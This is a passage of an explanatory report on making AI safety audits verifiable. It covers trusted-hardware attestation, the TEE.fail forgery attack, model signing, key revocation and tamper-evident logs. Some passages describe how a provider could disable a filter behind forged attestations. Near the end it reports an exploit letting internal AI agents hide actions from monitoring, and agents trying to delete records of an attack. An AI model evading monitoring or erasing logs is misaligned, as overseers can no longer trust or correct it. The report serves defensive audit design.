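The inference attestation covers a system prompt or safety filter only if the provider includes it in the measured software or has the TEE measure it separately.

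### What the prototype cost and scored

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. These enclaves had no access to a GPU, so they ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a CPU and stored its weights at 4 bits each to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat contains messages from real users, some of whom were trying to get toxic answers. For comparison, they also ran the same 4-bit model outside the enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

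| | Enclave, 4 cores | Processor, 4 cores | Processor, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

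The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but this figure is for an ordinary processor outside the enclave ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU). Inside the enclave the cost is $5.80, about 48 times that of the GPU. This is 2.2 times the cost on the ordinary processor, partly because the enclave needs a larger machine.

An auditor could run a single test this way. If the 1,000 answers in the invented example averaged 300 tokens, producing them in the enclave would cost about $17 and take 45 hours, compared with 36 cents and 25 minutes on the GPU. Serving users from the enclave would be impractical, because each 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes.

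The enclave itself made little difference to the scores. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between the three 4-bit runs to random token sampling. They attribute the larger gap between these runs and the GPU to the GPU's higher precision and different input length limit. The toxicity rates in the enclave and on the GPU differ by one answer in 500.

Amazon both makes the prototype's secure hardware and operates the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each user can choose which attestation to trust. This would protect the result better, because a forger would have to break the particular TEE that a user relies on. But it would also make the weights and questions easier to steal, since breaking any one of the TEEs would expose them.

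### Why the origin of a copy does not settle its behaviour

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could serve the full model M after an audit of the quantised copy M_q. The prepare protocol would then convince others that the audit was a valid approximation. The attestations establish two facts:

M_q = Q(M), where Q is the quantisation program

M_q has property P

A user of the full model needs to know that M has property P. This follows only if quantisation preserves P, and a signature cannot show that it does.

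In Kaya's measurements, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks at a rate about 10 percentage points below the original's. An attested audit of the copy would have reported the lower rate, even though the prepare protocol would have correctly confirmed where the copy came from. A dishonest developer could try to widen the gap by designing a model that misbehaves only at full precision, and the attestation could not rule this out.

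Schnabl and colleagues tested how much quantisation changed their model. Of 500 answers on ToxicChat, 10 were toxic at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. They say this might indicate that quantisation has little effect on toxicity. But only 1.78% of ToxicChat prompts are jailbreaks, so a sample of 500 would contain about nine. The test therefore gives almost no information about whether the quantised copies refuse equally often under attack.

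The provider can avoid the problem by serving the copy that the auditor tested. Alternatively, the auditor can test the full model, which requires secure hardware large enough to run it.

### Audits with several steps and parties

Real audits often involve more parties than one developer and one auditor, and existing designs need a new protocol for each arrangement. *Cove*, a framework from 2026, instead provides reusable attested computations. Users can combine several into a longer procedure in which every party keeps its own weights, code or data secret.

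*Cove* describes three applications of increasing complexity: answers with attested evidence of the model's capabilities, confidential benchmarks, and a procedure in which two parties verify capabilities for each other. Its developers have published the code and demonstrated the confidential benchmark from start to finish. Their implementation runs on TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines, through software called dstack. *Dstack* (2025) presents that software as a way to move protected programs between different vendors' TEEs, so that customers do not depend on one vendor.

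Reusable blocks should reduce the mistakes auditors make when they design a protocol from scratch. However, the result of a combined procedure is only as reliable as the attestation of each step. If an attacker can forge the attestation for an early step, such as converting the model, the later steps can run correctly and still certify the wrong model.

### Secure GPUs in commercial use

Schnabl and colleagues noted that secure GPUs existed but could not yet be combined to run a model too large for one. They expected that a production system on such GPUs might have an overhead as small as five times. NVIDIA has since added support for up to eight GPUs in one secure group, with encrypted links between them. In its tests on a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, the security features reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on load and prompt length. NVIDIA was testing its own product with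 one model, but the results suggest that overhead is no longer the main obstacle.

Cloud companies have begun to offer this hardware to ordinary customers. In October 2026, Google announced that it was making secure virtual machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs generally available and planned to extend the protection to whole racks, according to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*. In November it introduced a secure system built on its own AI chips, the TPU 8tx. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the AMD processor that hosts these chips checks each one's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory.

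Leading models already run on such systems. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to process personal data with its Gemini models. The user's device checks the server's attestation, and the servers check one another's. The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) quotes Google as saying that a server receives its credentials only if its attestation matches "internal reference values". Google, which runs the servers, therefore also decides what they should be running. The attestation checks protect users from an intruder or a rogue employee, but give an outside auditor little protection against a decision by Google itself.

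Since April 2026, Google has also offered a preview of Gemini on customers' own premises, using NVIDIA's security features to hide prompts and data from whoever operates the machines, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). Because the customer physically controls these servers, Google has to rely on the hardware to protect its weights.

Apple has published more than most companies about how outsiders can check its Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests too demanding for an iPhone. In June 2026 it extended the system from its own data centres to Google's. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish every program that runs on these servers, and its devices will connect only to software it has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple developed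 open-source software for the host machine, so outsiders can inspect that layer too. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Companies built these services mainly to keep users' data private, and their announcements do not connect an attestation to a safety evaluation. Making that connection would use much of the same technology, though. An auditor could evaluate one of Apple's published releases and record its measurement, and a device could then check for that measurement when it connects. The measurement would also have to cover the model's weights, which a company may load separately from its programs.

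### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack that let them forge attestations (*TEE.fail*, 2026). Their equipment, built with second-hand parts for under $1,000, observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and some companies had argued that only well-funded laboratories could carry out such attacks.

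The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update and that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. With this key, they could sign a statement that any software they chose was running in an Intel TEE, even when it was running on a machine with no protection.

They then tested what such a forgery could do to AI workloads. Using dstack, the software that *Cove* also relies on, they ran a program for chatting with a language model outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer, and the system accepted it as theirs, so they didn't need to steal a key from NVIDIA. Birkholz and colleagues had warned more generally that an attacker can submit evidence from a more trustworthy environment unless the verifier can confirm that the evidence came from the one being assessed.

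Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, so a physical attacker can steal secrets from AMD's TEEs too. However, the stolen keys were not the key that signs AMD's attestations.

The attack requires physical access, so a remote hacker could not use it. Chuang and colleagues did not report that anyone had forged attestations for a commercial AI service. But a forger needs access to only one genuine machine, because its key can sign false statements about software on any other. In the invented example, a provider with such a key could switch off its filter, raising the compliance rate from 1% to 10%, and still send each answer with an apparently valid attestation that the audited package was running.

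A related attack, WireTap, had appeared four weeks earlier. It also cost less than $1,000, took under 45 minutes and worked on older Intel servers, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Given both attacks, the weakness is unlikely to be limited to one processor model.

### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that it never designed its TEEs to resist them. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a simpler form of memory encryption that let Intel expand protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change this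 in existing processors.

The reply is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company. The hospital mainly fears hackers, other customers and careless administrators, and the cloud company has guards and locked cages to keep strangers away from the hardware. But an auditor is often checking a provider that owns its servers, so the party under suspicion also controls physical access to them. Some blockchain networks had the same problem because they let anyone join with a home machine that produced a valid attestation.

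### Checking where the machine is

Flashbots, a research group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, points out that an ordinary attestation identifies the model of processor, its firmware and the software it loaded, but does not show where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that several blockchain projects are now introducing. One is to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. The stricter one is to keep a list of individual processors known to be in secure places and reject all others, even those with valid attestations.

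RFC 9334 already allows a verifier to keep a list of particular devices' keys instead of trusting everything a manufacturer has made. A key stolen from a machine outside the list would then be useless. However, someone has to confirm where each listed processor is, notice if it moves, and make sure that nobody tampered with it before it was added.

Apple uses a similar approach for the servers it rents from Google. It keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak users' data, it also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. Someone who stole an Intel key would therefore still have to defeat the other vendor's check.

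Location checks work best when the provider and the data-centre operator are separate companies, because tampering with the machines would then require them to collude or one to deceive the other. If a provider runs its model in its own building, proof that the server is there does not help the auditor. Someone independent would have to control access to the machines or inspect them for tampering.

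### What the auditor still has to trust

Even with a secure building, an auditor depends on hardware that outsiders can examine only in part. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only one component of NVIDIA's system is open source, a module that connects the GPU to the operating system. The researchers could experiment with that module but had to infer how some other parts worked. A later security study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of certain commands sent to the GPU but not the data that organises them in a queue, and concluded that the system protects bulk data but not always the context around it. TechRadar notes that Google has yet to publish key security details of the TPU 8tx. In MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a governance researcher considers the difficulty of auditing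 hardware the biggest problem with trusted execution environments (TEEs).

Firmware, the low-level software built into the chip and its circuit board, is easier to replace than the hardware. An attestation includes the firmware version, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws. This doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported, and some flaws have no firmware fix. In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google described how a malicious host could infer data from a TDX virtual machine by observing patterns in its memory use. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) states that programmers can prevent this by following Intel's guidance when they write the software that runs inside the virtual machine. In an audit, such a leak threatens the secrecy of the questions and weights more directly than the accuracy of the result,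 but the auditor still has to trust that the programmers followed the guidance.

Reference values can be wrong without any attack. Some NVIDIA GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and keep working normally. This repair changes the measurements, and older drivers did not account for the change, so attestation failed on sound machines. NVIDIA told customers that such a failure was not a security problem and fixed it in a later driver. If false alarms like this are common, operators may get used to overriding them and let a real substitution through.

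An independent verifier can reduce the conflict of interest when a cloud company judges its own machines. DigiCert (2026), which issues security certificates for websites, announced a service, developed with Google, that will attest to systems in Google's cloud. Its signature will give an auditor stronger evidence if the values DigiCert checks against also come from outside Google, but the announcement does not say who will supply them.

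The hardest thing to verify is what the measured software does. A matching hash shows that the server loaded a particular program, but someone still has to read that program to find out whether it passes every answer through the filter or keeps copies of the auditor's questions. Many people can check this if the provider publishes the source code and anyone can build the identical program from it, but if the code is secret, the auditor may be the only outsider who has read it.

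A program that passes inspection can still have bugs. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that its design does not protect against vulnerabilities in the application. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so an attacker who later exploits such a bug can change the program's behaviour while the original attestation remains valid.

Settings that the program loads after measurement can have the same effect without any bug. Suppose the invented provider's program reads the filter's threshold from a file. Unless the program also measures that file, an operator can raise the threshold until the filter blocks nothing, and the attestation will still match the value in the auditor's report.

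## Signing keys and the people who hold them

Attestation, signed models, signed audit results, encrypted weights and public logs all depend on secret keys. A key is a short piece of data, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and the owner may not notice for months. An employee with permission to use a key can also misuse it without stealing it.

### What a thief could do with each key

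| Key | Usual holder | What a thief or dishonest holder could do | Who might notice | Past results in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's root key, which vouches for the keys in individual chips | Chip maker | Certify a fake chip and forge attestations for any software | Someone who checks chips against the maker's production records | Results that rely on that maker's attestations, unless they provably predate the theft |
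| Model publisher's signing key | Publisher's release staff | Sign altered weights as genuine | Anyone who compares the file's hash with the one in the audit report | Results linked to a model only by its name and signature |
| Key that decrypts the weights | Developer, or a key server it controls | Copy the weights and run them without a filter | Possibly nobody, though the key server's records might show an odd request | Claims that people can reach the model only through its filter |
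| Auditor's signing key | Auditor's staff | Publish false results in the auditor's name | The auditor, by comparing published reports with its own records | Signed reports without an independent timestamp |
| Log operator's signing key | Log operator | Sign false dates, or show different records to different readers | Outsiders who compare copies of the log | Results whose date or completeness rests on the log |
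| Key to a private test set | Auditor, or whoever wrote the questions | Read the questions and train a model on them | Possibly nobody, though the model might do much worse on new questions | Scores of models trained after the theft |

Theft of the chip maker's root key would affect more machines than theft of any other signing key. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from one Intel machine, and verifiers can reject that machine once they know about the theft. But a thief with the root key could certify any number of machines that don't exist, so verifiers would have to stop trusting every chip certified under that root.

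A company can replace a stolen signing key, and users can then reject whatever the thief signs next. Replacing a stolen decryption key does not take back anything the thief has already decrypted, such as the weights or the test questions. If the questions leak, the auditor has to write new ones. Scores still hold for models that finished training before the leak, but the auditor has to know when the leak happened to identify those models.

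### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which brings companies together to secure open-source software, introduced a common format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration files and tokenizer.
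2. It writes these hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files do not change.
4. The user downloads the model, the signature file and usually a certificate, which links a public key to the publisher's name.
5. The user's program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, verification fails.

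Signing the whole manifest stops an attacker from pairing genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another. Hashing each file separately saves time, because computers can hash several files at once and a user who needs only one of the available formats can check only the files for that format (Coalition for Secure AI, *Signing ML Artifacts*, 2025).

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes on its download site, the NGC Catalog. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it signs each one just before publication. The signature therefore reveals any later change to the files, but not changes made between training and signing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training as well, because an insider could tamper with a model in between.

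NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate, and verification would still succeed for a first-time user. Verifying with a certificate saved from an earlier download, or obtained from another source, would expose the swap.

Few other publishers sign their models this way yet. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) names the model-sharing site Kaggle alongside NVIDIA as an early success. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental.

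Auditors could sign their results with the same tools. The Coalition for Secure AI describes signed claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". In the invented example, the auditor could sign a statement that the model with a certain hash complied with 10% of 1,000 harmful requests on 1 March, and with 1% when a filter with a certain hash was in place. Anyone could then check that the auditor made this statement and that nobody had changed the figures. OMS now mainly covers file hashes, but OpenSSF plans to combine several kinds of claim in version 2.

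### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who vouched for a file, but the file may still be dangerous. Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a public signing service, warns in its *Threat Model* that a valid signature doesn't mean the software is good, or even that the signer should have signed it. For example, a publisher could put a valid signature on a model that complies with every harmful request.

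A signature, like a published hash, doesn't show which file a host is serving. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, points out that even if the host's staff are honest, malicious software on the machine could change the file after the check. Tinfoil therefore puts a hash of the weights into the attestation, and the operating system inside the TEE checks each block of the file against that hash as the server reads it. This makes loading a model take up to about 80% longer but doesn't slow its answers.

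### Requiring several people to sign

Distributors of ordinary software have long had to plan for stolen keys. The Update Framework (TUF), a 2009 design for secure software updates, gives different keys different jobs. Root keys sign a list of the keys that may do each of the other jobs. Another set of keys signs the list of approved files. A separate key, which has to stay online, regularly signs a short statement identifying the latest version of the lists. The root keys and the keys that approve files should stay offline, so a thief who breaks into the server gets only the online key, which cannot approve files.

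TUF can also require a threshold, a minimum number of signatures from different keys. Suppose five people each hold a root key, any three of them must sign, and each key has a 5% chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three keys is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

With a single key, the chance would be 5%. The group can also lose two keys and still sign. But the calculation is wrong if all five people work for one company and store their keys on the same type of device, because one attack could then compromise all the keys.

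Replacing keys on a schedule, called rotation, gives an attacker a chance to pass off a false key as the new one. TUF prevents this by requiring both the old and the new keys to sign the change. If the old root file needs two signatures and the new one needs three, at least two old keys and three new keys must sign the new file. A computer that has been offline for years downloads every root file it missed and checks each against the one before.

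If attackers steal enough root keys to meet the threshold, The Update Framework advises assuming that they have installed malware on users' machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible. The publisher would have to deliver new root keys by some other route.

An auditor could set a signing threshold for its own results, such as requiring two of three senior staff to sign each report, so that one dishonest employee could not publish a false result alone. Rotating or revoking keys would not prevent such a false report, because these measures only help after somebody discovers the misuse.

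### Keys for a single signature

Sigstore avoids long-lived signing keys. Its *Security model* describes how a publisher's program can create a new key pair in memory for each signature, without ever saving the private key to disk. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that links the new public key to that account. The program then signs the file and sends the signature and certificate to a transparency log, which records the time.

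A user's program later checks that the signature entered the log while the certificate was valid. It doesn't matter that the certificate has since expired, and there is no old key to steal.

The publisher now has to trust other parties instead. Someone who takes over the publisher's Google account can sign as the publisher, so an auditor that signs results through such an account should protect it with a second login step. An attacker who controls Sigstore's certificate authority can obtain certificates in anyone's name. A dishonest log operator could record a false time to make an expired certificate look valid, which is easier over short periods, according to Sigstore. Account owners can find certificates they never requested, but only if they search the public records.

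The keys for Sigstore's own services depend on a TUF root. The root has five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions, and three of them must sign to add new top-level keys.

Ordinary code-signing certificates last much longer. Since March 2026, industry rules have capped them at 460 days, down from 39 months, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. An undetected thief now has less time to use a stolen key, but could still have more than a year.

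### A key stolen on day 10

Suppose a model publisher starts using a signing key on day 0. A thief copies it on day 10, and the publisher discovers the theft on day 40. For those 30 days, both the publisher and the thief can produce valid signatures, and users cannot tell who made a given signature.

On day 40 the publisher revokes the key, telling users' software to stop accepting it. The publisher wants the signatures it made before the theft to remain valid, but the date written in a signed file can't show which ones those are, because the thief can write any date. An independent timestamp solves this problem. The IETF's *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (2001) describes how an outside authority signs a statement that certain data existed at a certain time. A signature with a timestamp from day 5 must have existed by then, before the thief had the key.

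The user's software accepts a signature only if its independent timestamp is dated before the day from which the publisher declares the key unsafe.

| Signature | No independent timestamps | Timestamps, *r* = day 10 | Timestamps, *r* = day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher signs a genuine model on day 5 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Publisher signs a genuine model on day 20 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
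| Thief signs an altered model on day 25 and dates it day 5 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

Without timestamps, users have to reject everything the key ever signed. With timestamps and a revocation date of day 10, the signature on the day-5 model stays valid. The publisher has to sign the day-20 model again with a new key, because nothing in its old signature distinguishes it from a forgery. If the publisher instead revokes the key from the day it discovered the theft, the forgery stays valid. Encryption Consulting says that a certificate authority must backdate the revocation to the suspected time of the compromise.

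Setting the revocation date too early means some extra signing for the publisher, but setting it too late can leave a malicious model in circulation. A publisher that is unsure should therefore choose the last day for which it can show that the key was safe. No revocation date helps users who checked the thief's signature before day 40 and installed the altered model.

A customer can still rely on an evaluation result after the theft, even if the publisher's signatures are no longer trustworthy. If the audit report gives the hash of the weights that produced the bare model's 10% compliance rate, the customer can hash their own copy and compare. The thief's altered model would fail this check, even on day 25, when its signature still looked valid. The customer then depends on the auditor's key instead of the publisher's.

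Timestamps are signed with their own keys, which someone has to distribute and protect. A post on the Openwall mailing list (2026) raises this problem, along with the question of how to revoke a signature on malware that already has a timestamp. If the publisher itself signed a dangerous file on day 5, a revocation date of day 10 would leave that signature valid, so users' software would also need a list of individual files to reject.

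### Revoking a key takes time

OpenAI had to replace signing keys twice in spring 2026. In May it reported that malware in TanStack, an open-source library, had infected two employees' devices and reached code repositories that held signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the incident affected keys for its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps, and that the company found no evidence of misuse.

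OpenAI announced this on 13 May but planned to wait until 12 June to fully revoke the macOS certificate, because revoking it immediately might have blocked new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. In the meantime, it worked to block new software signed with the old certificate from being notarized, the approval that macOS checks for before it opens an app. A user who overrode the warning about missing notarization could still have opened a fake app.

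The earlier case began on 31 March, when an automated process for signing macOS apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably did not obtain the signing certificate, but OpenAI replaced it anyway. The process had identified a component by a movable tag instead of a commit hash, so it had the same weakness as an audit that identifies a model by its alias. These keys sign apps, so neither case cast doubt on evaluations of OpenAI's hosted models.

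### Microsoft's key from 2016

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They forged the tokens that show Microsoft's email service a user has logged in, using a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, traces how this happened.

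The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but the company was still replacing such keys by hand and stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no system that automatically alerted the responsible staff to the age of active keys.

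The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion on 15 June when it saw unusual access to its email, and a rule it had written itself raised alerts the next day. The rule used a log that Microsoft offered only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had got the key. In September 2023 it named a probable source but later admitted it had no evidence for it. When the board completed its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

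An auditor whose key went missing in this way could be sure of excluding every forgery only by revoking the key from the day it was created, which would discard seven years of signed results. If the auditor had used a new key each year and timestamped every result, the theft of one key would cast doubt on only one year's results, because a thief could not obtain a timestamp for a past year.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

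A developer that lets another company host its model can encrypt the weights and withhold the key until the host's server proves what software it is running. Tinfoil supports this for customers who want to keep their weights secret from Tinfoil. Typically, the server starts a TEE, which sends its attestation to a key server. The key server compares the measurement in the attestation with those of approved software and, if it finds a match, sends the decryption key in a form that only that TEE can read.

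If the list contains only the audited package from the invented example, the host cannot remove the filter and still decrypt the weights. This protects even customers whose devices never check an attestation.

The protection depends on who can edit the list. If one of the host's employees can add an entry, that employee could approve a version of the package without the filter, and the key server would release the key. Customers whose devices accept only the audited measurement would lose their connection, but the rest would probably notice nothing. Anyone who can change the key server's software could bypass the list.

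The developer and the auditor could agree that both must sign any change to the list, much as TUF requires several signatures on a new root file. The auditor could then block an unsafe version, but it could also delay an urgent security fix. If the host gets an emergency key to avoid such delays, that key needs the same protection as the others.

Conditional release restricts an outside host much more than it restricts the developer, which usually still has the original weights and can run them anywhere. Removing a version from the list doesn't take the key back from servers that are already running it. A host with a forged attestation could also get the key, and after that no change to the list would make the weights secret again. An auditor that protects its test questions in the same way runs the same risk.

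## Logs and what they can prove

Signing keys limit who can approve a change to a system. Investigators need logs, the records that software writes as events happen, to find out afterwards whether anyone changed the system and which users the change affected. The provider usually keeps these logs, even when its own conduct is in question, so an auditor needs to know how much of them an outsider can check.

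### Three kinds of record

In the invented example, the auditor measured a compliance rate of 1% on 1 March, and the provider replaced the filter on 1 April. Suppose that one of the provider's customers complains on 20 May about harmful answers from Model X. Investigators would need three sets of records.

| Record | Contents | Question it answers after the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation transcripts | The auditor's requests, the system's answers and the grader's verdicts | Was 1% the right figure for the system tested on 1 March? |
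| Deployment changes | Every change to the weights, software, prompt, filter or routing, with its time | Was the audited filter still running when the harmful answers went out? |
| Requests served | Users' requests, the answers they received and the configuration that produced each one | How many users received harmful answers, and since when? |

Investigators with only the list of changes could date the new filter to 1 April but could not count the harmful answers it let through. If they had only the requests, they might see harmful answers increase in April but would have to guess why. They would also need the transcripts to rule out a miscount by the auditor in March. A public changelog cannot replace the full list of changes, because the provider decides what goes into it.

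### Three properties of a reliable log

An investigator needs any log to have three properties:

- Its entries are unaltered, so each one reads as it did when the software wrote it.
- It is complete, so every event of the kind it covers has an entry.
- Everyone sees the same log, so two readers who ask for the first 1,000 entries get the same entries in the same order.

The provider could hide its filter change by violating any one of these. It could edit the entry in May to describe a routine restart, or never write the entry. It could keep two logs, showing its engineers the one with the entry and the auditor the one without. Cryptography can expose the edited entry and, with help from outsiders, the second log, but it cannot by itself reveal that an entry was never written.

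### A Merkle tree with four entries

A provider could publish a hash of its whole log every day, and any later edit would change that hash. But a reader who wanted to check one entry would have to download the entire log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. Take a log of deployment changes with four entries:

1. 1 March: the audited configuration goes live.
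2. 12 March: an identical server replaces a dead one.
3. 1 April: a new filter goes live.
4. 15 April: engineers update the inference engine.

The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains:

h₁ = H(entry 1), and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The log operator signs and publishes the root. If someone later edits entry 3, h₃ changes, and so do h₃₄ and the root. An auditor who saved the old root, which is only 32 bytes with a common hash function, can detect the edit.

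An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The reader hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks that the result equals the signed root. Doubling the log's length adds only one hash to the proof. For a million entries, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and for a billion it needs 30.

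A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. If the provider adds entries 5 and 6, the log's software hashes them into h₅₆ and computes:

new root = H(old root, h₅₆)

A reader who saved the old root needs only h₅₆ to confirm that the first four entries have not changed. Proofs for other log lengths require a few more hashes but also stay short as the log grows.

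Consistency proofs also let an auditor detect backdating. Suppose the provider first records its new filter on 20 May and writes "1 April" in the entry. An auditor who saved the 19 May root can see that the entry comes after everything that root covered, so the provider must have added it later.

### Witnesses and Certificate Transparency

An operator can keep two versions of a log and sign a root for each. Readers of either version would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs and notice nothing wrong. Two readers with different signed roots for the same number of entries could prove that the operator had cheated, but customers and auditors rarely compare roots.

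With witnesses, the comparison becomes routine. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last root it saw, demands a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. Readers then reject any root without enough witness signatures. Witnesses don't need to read the entries, so witnessing takes few resources and does not expose confidential records.

Suppose there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* signatures. To get *k* signatures on each of two conflicting roots, the operator needs at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. With five witnesses, three would have to cheat if the threshold were four, but only one if it were three.

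Certificate Transparency has used public logs on a very large scale since 2013. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and a dishonest or hacked certificate authority could issue one for somebody else's site. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject new certificates unless they have promises from at least two logs. Independent monitors download the logs and check their roots, which is much of what a witness does. Some newer kinds of log also require witness signatures. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, which is how Google discovered in 2015 that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

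### When an event never enters the log

These proofs apply only to entries that someone submitted. If the provider never submits entry 3, the other three entries still form a valid tree with valid proofs, and every witness can honestly sign its root. An entry can also be false when it is submitted. The log would preserve the false statement with evidence of roughly when the provider made it, which could help investigators later, but it would not show that the statement was false.

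Certificate Transparency largely avoids the problem of missing entries because browsers refuse unlogged certificates, which makes such certificates nearly useless. An AI service could apply the same rule to deployment changes by having users' software connect only to a server whose attested measurement appears in a public log. The provider could not then deploy new measured software without logging it. It could still change a setting that the software loads after measurement without logging the change.

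This remedy does not work for evaluations, because no user's software rejects a model when an unfavourable test result is missing. A lot of testing can happen out of sight, as with Meta's 27 private variants on LMArena. An auditor could log the start of each run before sending the first question, so that an abandoned run would leave an entry with no result. But a provider that tests privately on its own machines could still choose which runs to disclose.

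The provider could return a signed receipt with the answer to each request, much like the promise that a certificate log returns. A customer could later demand an inclusion proof for that receipt. If the provider had left a random 1% of answers out of its log, customers who together checked 300 random receipts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing answer.

Receipts don't cover a company's internal use of its models, because no outside customer holds one. METR found in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) when the review began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every such run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR also estimated that the monitoring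 system could cover only about 75 to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. It found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

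These figures show that a company's own oversight system can miss a substantial share of what its models do. They don't measure how many records were missing, because an unmonitored action may still appear in a log.

Models may interfere with the records too. The Business Times reports in *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks* that OpenAI's agents tried to delete or alter records of their actions during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A log is therefore more reliable if neither the provider's staff nor the model can access the program that writes it.

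### Recording inside secure hardware

One way to protect the recorder is to run it in the same TEE as the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such a design for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants don't tailor their applications to the model, but an appeals board must be able to check which model and rules the agency used.

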